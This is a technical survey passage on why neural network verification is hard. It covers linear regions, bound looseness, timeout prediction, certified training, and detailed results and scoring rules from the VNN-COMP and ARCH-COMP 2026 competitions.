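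A deep neuron creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves. The ten-layer zigzag does this because its weights are chosen so that every slope of one layer crosses all the switching points of the next. Random weights rarely line up this way, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient-based training does not easily find such weights. They tested this by training networks to memorise random data, a task where more regions should help. The number of regions after training was still similar to the number before.

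Training changes the number of linear regions a little. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, a related 2019 paper, a digit classifier with three layers of 64 ReLUs had about 40,000 regions in a two-dimensional slice of its inputs. The number of regions fell early in training and then rose, because the regions first grew larger and then shrank.

These results depend on how training starts. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a way to give networks exponentially many linear regions at the start and keep them during training. An engineer therefore can't assume that every trained network has few regions, and counting them is difficult. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) note that full enumeration is prohibitively slow and that the usual formulas give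 the same bound for all networks of the same dimensions. They instead estimate the count for a given trained network by sampling its activation patterns.

Most specifications for image networks allow only small changes to one image, so the number of linear regions near that image matters more than the total number. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the number of regions in a small ball around a data point by 2^C, where C is the number of ReLUs that may switch inside the ball. If C is 0, the network is linear throughout the ball and verification is trivial. The paper finds relatively few regions when the ball is small. This explains how a verifier can prove properties of an image network that has far too many regions to enumerate.

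Enumeration is fast when a network has few regions. A large number of regions doesn't prove that verification is slow, though, because one bound can cover millions of them. Random weights don't make every problem about networks easy either. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows, under a complexity assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn certain networks with one hidden layer from examples, even if their weights look random. This result is only an analogy for verification, because a learner has to find the weights and a verifier already knows them.

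### Margins and loose bounds

A proof succeeds once the error in the bound is smaller than the distance between the network's true maximum and the limit. In the earlier two-ReLU example, the true maximum is 4, and the work needed depends on the limit:

| Limit on y | Distance from the true maximum | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | Interval bounds |
| 5 | 1 | Back-substitution |
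| 4.5 | 0.5 | Back-substitution and one split |
| 3.99 | −0.01 | A violating input near (1, 1) |

The last specification is false, but only about one allowed input in 213,000 violates it. Random testing would probably take a long time to find a violation. A search that follows the gradient would go straight to (1, 1).

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds problems that vary these sources of difficulty separately. All the specifications are true by construction, so a failed proof always means the verifier was too weak or too slow.

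One way to make a problem with loose bounds is to use pairs of neurons that can't both be off. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the two neurons have input sums x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1. These add up to 0.2, so at least one is always 0.1 or more. Bounding the neurons separately shows only that each output lies between 0 and 1.1, which allows both to be 0. The network can contain many such pairs, each with two unstable neurons.

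To make a problem with a small margin, Troxell and colleagues compute a network's exact safe radius with a mixed-integer program and then allow changes just below it. They can also increase a network's size without changing the answer. The function

t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β)

equals t for every x between α and β. If each input first passes through such a function, the rest of the network receives the same values whatever the input. Both ReLUs stay off, so in exact arithmetic interval bounds give the exact output in one pass, however large the rest of the network is. Size alone therefore doesn't make verification hard.

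Hidden violations are another source of difficulty. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a flaw that no efficient test can detect. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks with violations that common search methods are unlikely to find. Ladner and colleagues report that, on the 60 problems in the 2026 competition's version, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and PyRAT, another verifier, found seven. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that uses a standard gradient search, found none.

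### Predicting which proofs will time out

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, tested how well measurements like these predict running time. They ran three verifiers on up to 11 sets of image problems with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Every ten seconds, a statistical model estimated whether the verifier would finish in time. If the model was at least 99% confident that it would not, the program stopped the run.

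The model used measurements of the problem at the start, such as the number of unstable neurons, the initial bounds, and how close an adversarial search had come to a violation. It also used measurements of the progress of branch and bound, such as the number of subproblems and the current overall bound.

Total running time fell by 64% on average, and the verifiers solved almost as many problems as before. The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN.

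| Problem set | Problems | Solved, full runs | GPU hours | Solved, early stopping | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 960 | 868 | 31.4 | 868 | 22.0 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 980 | 979 | 1.3 | 969 | 1.0 |
| Small colour images, "Marabou" set | 500 | 193 | 51.7 | 192 | 2.5 |
| Small colour images, transformer | 500 | 251 | 41.9 | 251 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 500 | 361 | 24.7 | 360 | 4.9 |

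Early stopping saved the most time where many runs would have timed out. On the small convolutional network, the verifier normally solved all but one problem, so the model had too few timeouts to learn from. Early stopping saved little time there and left ten problems unsolved that the verifier would otherwise have solved.

The most useful measurements described the verifier's search. For α,β-CROWN, these were the number of subproblems and the current lower bound. The starting bounds mattered mainly in the first checks. However, the starting measurements were the most important on the fully connected digit networks, where α,β-CROWN also used a mixed-integer solver. The most important of these was how close the adversarial search had come to a violation. That distance also predicted timeouts better than the difference between the network's two highest scores on the original image, which is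 a cruder measure of how close the decision boundary is.

The number of unstable neurons had little influence. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this is because the number limits the depth of a complete search tree, which the verifiers could not complete in the time available.

Predicting the running time was harder than predicting a timeout. After ten seconds, the model's predictions for the remaining problems had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual running times of α,β-CROWN on the 5 × 100 network. On the Marabou set, the correlation was 0.59 for α,β-CROWN and 0.15 for the verifier VeriNet. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that these predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful.

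They also trained a separate model for each verifier and problem set, using the same network for training and testing. The 64% saving is therefore good evidence that a model can predict which runs will fail when it has been trained on problems from the same network. It doesn't show that measurements from a small controller predict the running time for a larger one. An engineer who checks one controller many times could collect the necessary training data, but would have to test whether the model still worked after the controller was retrained.

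### Making a network harder without changing its function

Comparing different problems can't isolate the effect of unstable neurons, because other things vary too. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment by using ReluSplitter, a program that makes neurons unstable without changing what the network computes.

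In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) has an input sum between 3 and 7, so it is always on. ReluSplitter replaces it with three neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
c = max(0, a − b + 4.5)

For any number v, max(0, v) − max(0, −v) = v. So a − b equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, and c equals the original neuron's output. But the input sum of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. The example network goes from two unstable neurons to four, and the upper bound on the number of activation patterns rises from 4 to 16.

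Most of this added difficulty is artificial. Since a and b have opposite input sums, they are never both on, and the network still computes the same linear function in each region where it did before. A verifier that bounds a and b separately ignores the link between them and has to recover it by splitting.

On a set of fully connected digit networks, ReluSplitter made verification more than five times slower on average. On two sets of convolutional and residual networks, some problems that verifiers had solved within 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200 seconds once ReluSplitter had transformed the networks. Li and Nguyen kept the function and specification the same, so neither can explain the slowdown. But transforming a layer adds neurons and an extra layer, and some of the slowdown may come from the larger size.

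This result is compatible with the timeout study, in which unstable neurons had a weak influence. Adding unstable neurons to a network can make a proof much slower even if their total number is a poor way to rank different problems by difficulty.

Better verifiers can offset some of this added difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in a set of original and transformed networks, while the fifth-place tool solved 94. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same connection to speed up proofs instead, by exploiting stable neurons.

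### Training networks to be easy to verify

Training can also be used to find weights that make proofs easy. Adversarial training searches for an input that makes the network fail and adjusts the weights to correct it. Certified training computes a bound that holds for all allowed inputs and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. In the two-ReLU example, adversarial training would try to lower the true maximum of 4, while certified training with interval bounds would try to lower the interval bound of 6.

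Several groups proposed certified training in 2018. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used a convex relaxation; Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev used methods from program analysis; and Sven Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds. Later methods combined these ideas, and other methods trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons.

Training a network to have lower interval bounds makes it less accurate. An interval bound of 6 assumes that both ReLUs output 2, which no input can cause. Training that lowers this bound therefore restricts the network in order to prevent something that cannot happen. MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, reduces this loss of accuracy by combining an adversarial objective with one based on interval bounds. Giving the interval bounds less weight leaves the network freer to fit the data, but verifying the network then takes more computation.

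The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed for the 2026 competition, measures how much work remains. It uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each one, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

| Images | Change per pixel | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
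|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time between them. The other 95% ended in a proof or a violation, so networks trained this way are usually much easier than the worst case.

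The timeouts still matter because they can hide which network is more robust. For the standard-width network in the first row, the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the timed-out images are robust. For the wide network, it is between 60.28% and 74.61%, so the wide network may be more robust even though a smaller share of its images was proved robust.

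The networks trained for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, probably because training for larger changes restricts a network more strongly. But the 8/255 networks classified only about 57% of the images correctly. Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, although they are often larger and usually have almost no provable robustness to changes of this size.

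For the competition, Kaulen chose ten problems per network and deliberately included many hard ones. Of the 60 problems, 18 had timed out in the original runs. The time limit averaged six minutes per problem, shorter than in those runs. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 38 problems by finding 27 proofs and 11 violations, and Vibecheck solved 33. Because many of the problems were chosen for their difficulty, 38 out of 60 is not the success rate for certified networks in general.

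Training also affects how long controllers take to verify, as seen with the two robot-navigation controllers that had the same layer sizes. Instead of losing accuracy, a controller may control the system less well. For example, a car whose controller was trained on loose bounds might brake earlier than necessary, because training would also have penalised collisions that the bounds include but that could not happen.

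## What the verification competitions measure

Two annual competitions run many verifiers on the same problems. VNN-COMP covers single networks, and ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop systems. Both record running times, but neither is designed to measure how running time grows with problem size.

### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

Each problem in VNN-COMP, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and its proposer sets the time limits. The rules cap the total for one benchmark at six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The limits range from 20 seconds per instance for a set of sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes per instance for an image network with 138 million parameters.

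The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. A benchmark entered this track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Six other benchmarks, with 245 instances in total, formed an extended track. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost and supplied its own settings for its tool.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 |
| Correct counterexample | 10 |
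| Timeout, crash or "unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −150 |

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight however many instances it contains. Solving one of the 12 problems in the cersyve benchmark of safety certificates adds about 8.3 points to a leading tool's final score, while solving one of the 1,080 sentence problems adds about 0.09. Because of this weighting, the verifier NNV beat a newer one called Bright by 1149.5 to 1000.5, although Bright solved 57 more instances.

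Tools earn no extra points for speed. Earlier competitions gave a time bonus, but *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers had dropped it. The organisers still measure how long each tool takes to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026, but use this only to adjust the time limits.

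### Equal scores, different running times

The published results include the time for each instance. The table shows how many seconds three tools took on four of the ACAS Xu problems. The specification holds in all four, the networks are the same size, and the limit was 116 seconds per problem.

| Problem | PyRAT | nnenum | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| B | 1.83 | 61.5 | 13.2 |
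| C | 1.93 | 77.5 | 14.7 |
| D | 2.12 | 38.9 | 99.3 |

Each of the three tools earned 40 points for these problems. They were almost equally fast on problem A, but Act took 47 times as long as PyRAT on problem D. With a limit of 30 seconds, PyRAT would still have earned 40 points, Act 30 and nnenum 10. The ranking therefore depends partly on time limits that the proposers chose to fit the six-hour budget.

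The score also doesn't show how much more time a tool needed to finish. A tool gets zero whether its proof would take 117 seconds or a year.

### How to read a cactus plot

VNN-COMP reports summarise running times in cactus plots. To draw one, the organisers sort each tool's solved instances from fastest to slowest. The horizontal axis gives the number of instances solved, and the vertical axis gives the time for the slowest of them. A tool's curve reaches further right if it solved more instances and sits lower if it was faster.

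For the four problems above, nnenum's curve would pass through 1.12, 38.9, 61.5 and 77.5 seconds, and Act's through 1.02, 13.2, 14.7 and 99.3. The last point is for problem C on nnenum's curve and problem D on Act's, so two points at the same horizontal position can come from different problems.

The horizontal axis of a cactus plot counts solved problems, not neurons, so the steep rise often seen at the right of a curve does not show that time grows exponentially with network size. Act's curve, for example, rises by a factor of 97 over four networks of the same size. If the organisers added 50 easy problems, every curve would move to the right without any change in the tools. The plot also omits the time spent on unsolved problems, because a tool's curve ends at its last solved problem.

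A scaling curve would need network size on the horizontal axis, networks of several sizes with similar training and specifications, and some way of showing timeouts.

### The results in 2026 and 2025

The table lists the six highest scores in the regular track, out of a possible 2,400. The 2025 places come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

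| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | New |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN was best or joint best on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its developers had proposed seven of them, though for some they removed the problems that plain CROWN could already prove.

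The ACAS Xu results show how much verifiers have improved. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Reluplex needed about 50 hours for property 6. Each of the three tools now proves it within 116 seconds, at least 1,500 times faster. Part of that gain comes from newer hardware. Because the networks have stayed the same, the results also don't show how verification time grows with network size.

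Scores from different years are hard to compare. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, which raised the maximum score from 1,600 to 2,400. Each score also depends on that year's best tool, and seven tools finished in 2025 and 13 in 2026. PyRAT also moved from a machine without a graphics processor to a machine with one.

NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth place, yet both reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is right, the fall came from new competitors and different problems, not from a change in the tool. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

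Developers sometimes give more direct evidence of improvement. In the 2025 report, the α,β-CROWN team says that its Clip-and-Verify technique, which discards parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation, cut the total running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half.

A verifier with a low total score can still do well on particular benchmarks. The verifier nnenum finished 11th in 2026 but solved every problem in two benchmarks, one on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts and one on steering a taxiing aircraft. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many instances that the other did not. An engineer with one controller may therefore get a faster proof from a low-ranked tool.

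### Vibecheck, a verifier written with AI

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they built it by instructing an AI system. They took two months and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Bak was also one of the competition's organisers.

Vibecheck combines many methods from other verifiers, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programs and the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". They also worked on that year's version of nnenum, which Bak introduced in 2021. It scored 489.3, less than a quarter of Vibecheck's score.

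This result shows that two experts with an AI coding tool can build a leading verifier in two months. It also makes complexity analysis more urgent. Wehbe and Bak list their methods but give no formula for the running time. If even the developers are unsure whether their search algorithm is new, someone has to work out from the code what it does before analysing how its running time grows.

The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck among the 3,373 instances of the regular track. This is good evidence that its code is reliable, but it doesn't prove soundness, because they don't know the right answer to most instances.

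### Wrong answers and unsound tools

A verifier's running time means little if its answer may be wrong. For example, a program that prints "true" without reading the network is very fast, and it is correct whenever the specification holds.

SobolBox, which finished 12th, samples inputs, refines the most promising ones by optimisation and checks whether any violate the specification. If it finds no violation and the outputs it has seen stay within the limits, it can report that the specification holds. Its developer, Sarthak Das, acknowledges that such answers are unsound.

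SobolBox took 66.3, 65.7, 66.5 and 65.7 seconds on problems A to D. Its time hardly changes because it never has to complete a proof, but a plot of time against problem difficulty would make it appear to scale extremely well.

Such answers lose points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox got the full 100 points on the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, where 59 of the 60 specifications hold, and on a benchmark of lattice networks. On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck. But it also gave two wrong answers, and the 300-point penalty reduced its score for that benchmark to zero.

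A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses "true" gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times out of 16 (about 94%). This discourages careless guesses, but a tool can still gain points by guessing on a benchmark where nearly every specification holds.

The penalty can still change the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence problems but got 86 wrong, so it received no points for that benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have gained about 89 points and finished third, just ahead of PyRAT.

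Some errors have nothing to do with the proof method. A verifier called Agate had 955 wrong answers because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. It finished last with a score of zero.

Surprising competition results can be hard to judge. On the ViT benchmark, which contains 200 problems on small image transformers, Act reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so Act got full marks. Act may have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's proposers had removed most problems with violations that a standard search could find, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose unsound verifiers.

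Brix and colleagues describe an earlier error of this kind, which the α,β-CROWN team found on the same benchmark. The 2024 competition version of Marabou had a soundness problem because it called Gurobi, which could report that no violation existed where one was expected.

SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden violations, tests for such errors. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems but answered the other wrongly, so it earned 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53 and earned 530. NeuralSAT's eight wrong answers cancelled out its 27 correct ones.

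It would be more reliable to require a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Checking and storing these proofs would add to the total time and storage that verification needs.

### Rounding and counterexamples

A counterexample is easy to check in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Two programs that run the same network can produce slightly different outputs, for example because they add the same numbers in a different order. When an output is close to the limit set by the specification, this difference can determine whether the input counts as a violation.

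Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a true specification could be judged false. In the two-ReLU example, the specification y ≤ 4 holds whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But the input (1.00002, 1), just outside that range, gives y = 4.00006. If the competition accepts that input, one tool can correctly prove the specification while another earns points for refuting it.

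In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and sorted the counterexamples by the output:

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Violates the specification | Full points, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty |
| Allowed | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for a tool that claimed a proof |
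| Allowed | Misses by more | Wrong answer |
| Not allowed | Any | Wrong answer |

The input (1, 1) gives y = 4, which falls in the second row. A tool that submits this input gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves y ≤ 4. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, but the correct proof is not penalized.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference program also rounds. Most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU, but they make no such claim for GPUs. A faster run on a GPU may therefore give a weaker guarantee than a slower run on a CPU.

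### Closed loops at ARCH-COMP 2026

Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks in the closed-loop category of ARCH-COMP. The plants change continuously, while most of the controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next reading. The category does not award points or rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues write that the aim is to show what existing tools can do. All four tools ran on the same server, which had a 64-core processor.

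These are the times in seconds for three of the benchmarks, one of which has two controllers:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Robot navigation, adversarial training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 411.6 | 134.9 | No result | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | No result | No proof |

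immrax is the fastest on cruise control and the slowest on the adversarially trained navigation controller. But immrax solves a different problem from the other tools. It cannot yet handle a controller that holds its command for a tenth of a second, so it assumes that the network reacts to the state at every instant.

This change can reverse the result. The other three tools proved that the controller swings a pendulum into a safe range within half a second. When the controller reacts continuously, it fails, and immrax found a violation in 0.028 seconds. Both results are correct because they apply to different systems.

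The tools also divide the starting states differently. CROWN-Reach used 640 parts for the navigation controller with standard training and 25 for the adversarially trained one. It handled the parts in parallel, so 26 times as many parts took only six times as long. For the cart with a rotating actuator, JuliaReach worked through 240 parts one after another in 66 seconds, while CROWN-Reach used 12 parts and took 2.9 seconds.

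Some recorded times are for an easier version of the problem. JuliaReach's entry for the quadrotor is 9.5 seconds with the result "unknown". In that run, JuliaReach proved the specification for starting ranges a hundredth as wide as the official ones in each of six variables. CROWN-Reach verified the full problem in almost an hour by dividing it into 1,024 parts.

The same tool can take very different amounts of time in different experiments. In the timings by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, CORA took 60.4 seconds for cruise control, 19 times as long as at ARCH-COMP. It took 265.1 seconds for the navigation controller with standard training, which is faster than at ARCH-COMP, so no single conversion factor relates the two sets of timings. For the competition, CORA's developers had tuned its settings for every benchmark.

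Comparisons between years are more reliable at ARCH-COMP than at VNN-COMP, because ARCH-COMP used the same 12 benchmarks and the same type of machine in 2025 and 2026. JuliaReach changed the most. After its developers reworked their software libraries, its time for the cart fell from 232 to 66 seconds, and its time for a double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes. The tools solved almost the same problems in both years.

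Controller size does not explain which benchmarks remain hard. All the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. One of the hardest problems, balancing a pole on a cart, has only four state variables. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that error builds up over so many steps. Only CORA found a proof, which took 227 seconds and covered starting ranges 40% as wide as the official ones.

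## How to compare tools on large networks

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), is the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, at least half of them in under ten seconds each. Some of the specifications let only one of the image's 150,528 colour values change, so the verifier only has to check the network's outputs along a single line of inputs. The results therefore don't show that α,β-CROWN can verify every network of this size.

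### What makes a network large

The table compares six benchmarks from the competition, using figures from Ladner and colleagues. The last two columns count proofs and violations together.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit per problem | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 1,030 s | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
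| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 600 s | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Quadrotor Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here. PyRAT proved 15 specifications for VGG-16 but none of the 68 true ones for the quadrotor network, which has 275 parameters. PyRAT had much less time for each quadrotor problem, but each of those problems also covers a ring of states, while each VGG-16 problem covers small changes to one image.

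A comparison should therefore report several measures of size:

| Measure | What it mainly affects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Memory for the weights, time to run the network | Many weights may be zero |
| Neurons | Number of activation functions to bound | Most may be always on or always off |
| Unstable neurons | Upper limit on the number of subproblems | The count depends on the bounding method |
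| Inputs | Number of parts when splitting the input region | Only inputs that vary matter |
| Width of the region | Number of unstable neurons | A wider region may contain an obvious violation |

A network's parameter count can differ greatly from its neuron count. A convolutional layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 neurons but only ten parameters, because every neuron uses the same nine weights and one bias. A fully connected layer of the same size would have 100 million weights.

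A fairer comparison counts the unstable neurons in each problem once, with a fixed method such as CROWN, and uses that count for every tool. If each tool counts them with its own bounds, the tool with the tightest bounds appears to have received the easiest problems.

Once a specification is false, widening the input region shortens verification instead of lengthening it, because a wider region contains more violations and a search finds one sooner. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark tests three networks on three images each, with five sizes of allowed change per image. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of these 45 problems and proved none. If the results run from the smallest change to the largest, as the pattern of times suggests, eight of the nine images had no answer at the smallest change. For one of those eight, the four larger changes took 3.36, 1.68, 1.32 and 1.19 seconds.

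### The largest networks verified so far

VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but the vision transformers are closer in design to modern AI systems. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made the transformers small. They have two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer, and use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The specifications allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

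The competition's language benchmark has 1,080 sentence problems. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The specification covers the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of rewordings. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled every problem. Their proofs cover only the small network and not the language model, so a new rewording may fall outside the box.

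Other researchers have tried to verify parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It examines attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones, and tests whether a finding about one input holds for every input close to it. The experiment on the second layer covered 12 attention heads at eight positions in each of five texts, or 480 cases. With a radius of 0.001, a method based on polynomial zonotopes certified 47.9% of the cases, while CROWN certified one case (0.2%).

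In the same experiments, CROWN did better than interval bounds on small models but worse on GPT-2. Rankings of methods on small networks may therefore not hold on larger ones.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to verify language models and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also encloses a transformer's behaviour instead of computing it exactly. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for proving that a model remains fair when someone replaces words with synonyms. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, September 2026), which works towards enclosures for large GPT models.

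These results are very far from verifying a deployed language model. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The GPT-2 experiment covers attention in an early layer, not the text the model writes. There is also no agreed way to express a requirement such as "never give dangerous advice" as inequalities on a network's outputs, and without one, even a much faster verifier could not check it.

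### Different tools solve different problems

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 images. They tested 100 images per network and left every tool on its default settings, as a typical user would. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

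The main analysis allowed each pixel to change by 0.012. On the ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, at least one of the five CPU-based tools solved 972 of 2,500 problems, but no problem was solved by all five. According to König, at least one of the three GPU-based tools solved 2,364 of the same 2,500 problems, and all three solved 1,048 in common.

Overlap is a crude measure, because a single weak tool can make it small. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, an earlier version of the study by König, Bosman and colleagues, uses two better measures. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of problems that no other tool in the group can solve. Its Shapley value is the number of new problems it solves when the tools are added to the group one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

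Suppose tools A and B solve the same 90 problems and tool C solves ten others. The marginal contributions are 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, because A and B each solve every problem the other solves. The Shapley values are 45, 45 and 10. A ranking by problems solved would put C last, although an engineer who already has A could solve ten more problems by adding C and no more by adding B.

In the CPU study, Neurify and VeriNet both did well on the CIFAR-10 networks, and each solved many problems that the other did not. An engineer can exploit such differences with a portfolio, which runs several tools in parallel, each on its own processor, and stops at the first answer. Another kind of portfolio uses less computation by running only the tool that a statistical model predicts will be best for each problem.

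### Equal hardware and equal tuning

In VNN-COMP, developers tune their own tools for benchmarks they have already seen, so the results show what experts can achieve. König and colleagues used default settings, which show what a newcomer gets. The same tools can therefore rank differently under the two approaches.

A third option is automated configuration, in which a program tries many settings on practice problems and keeps those that work best. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos that applies this to α,β-CROWN. In a comparison, every tool should get the same amount of computation for this search, because tuning only the newest tool would make it look better than it is. The practice networks should not appear in the test.

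Tools are best compared on machines that cost the same, since some tools need a graphics processor and others can't use one. König and colleagues found that a cloud machine with a graphics processor and 32 processor cores cost about 1.4 times as much as one without the graphics processor. They also gave each tool only the problems it could process. If a tool does not support a problem's activation function, the results should list that problem as unsupported, not as a timeout.

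The choice of problems can also favour some tools over others. For instance, Kaulen's benchmark of networks with certified training includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve, which puts that tool at a disadvantage. Removing the easy problems separately at each network size can also hide how difficulty grows with network size, because the remaining problems may be about equally hard at every size.

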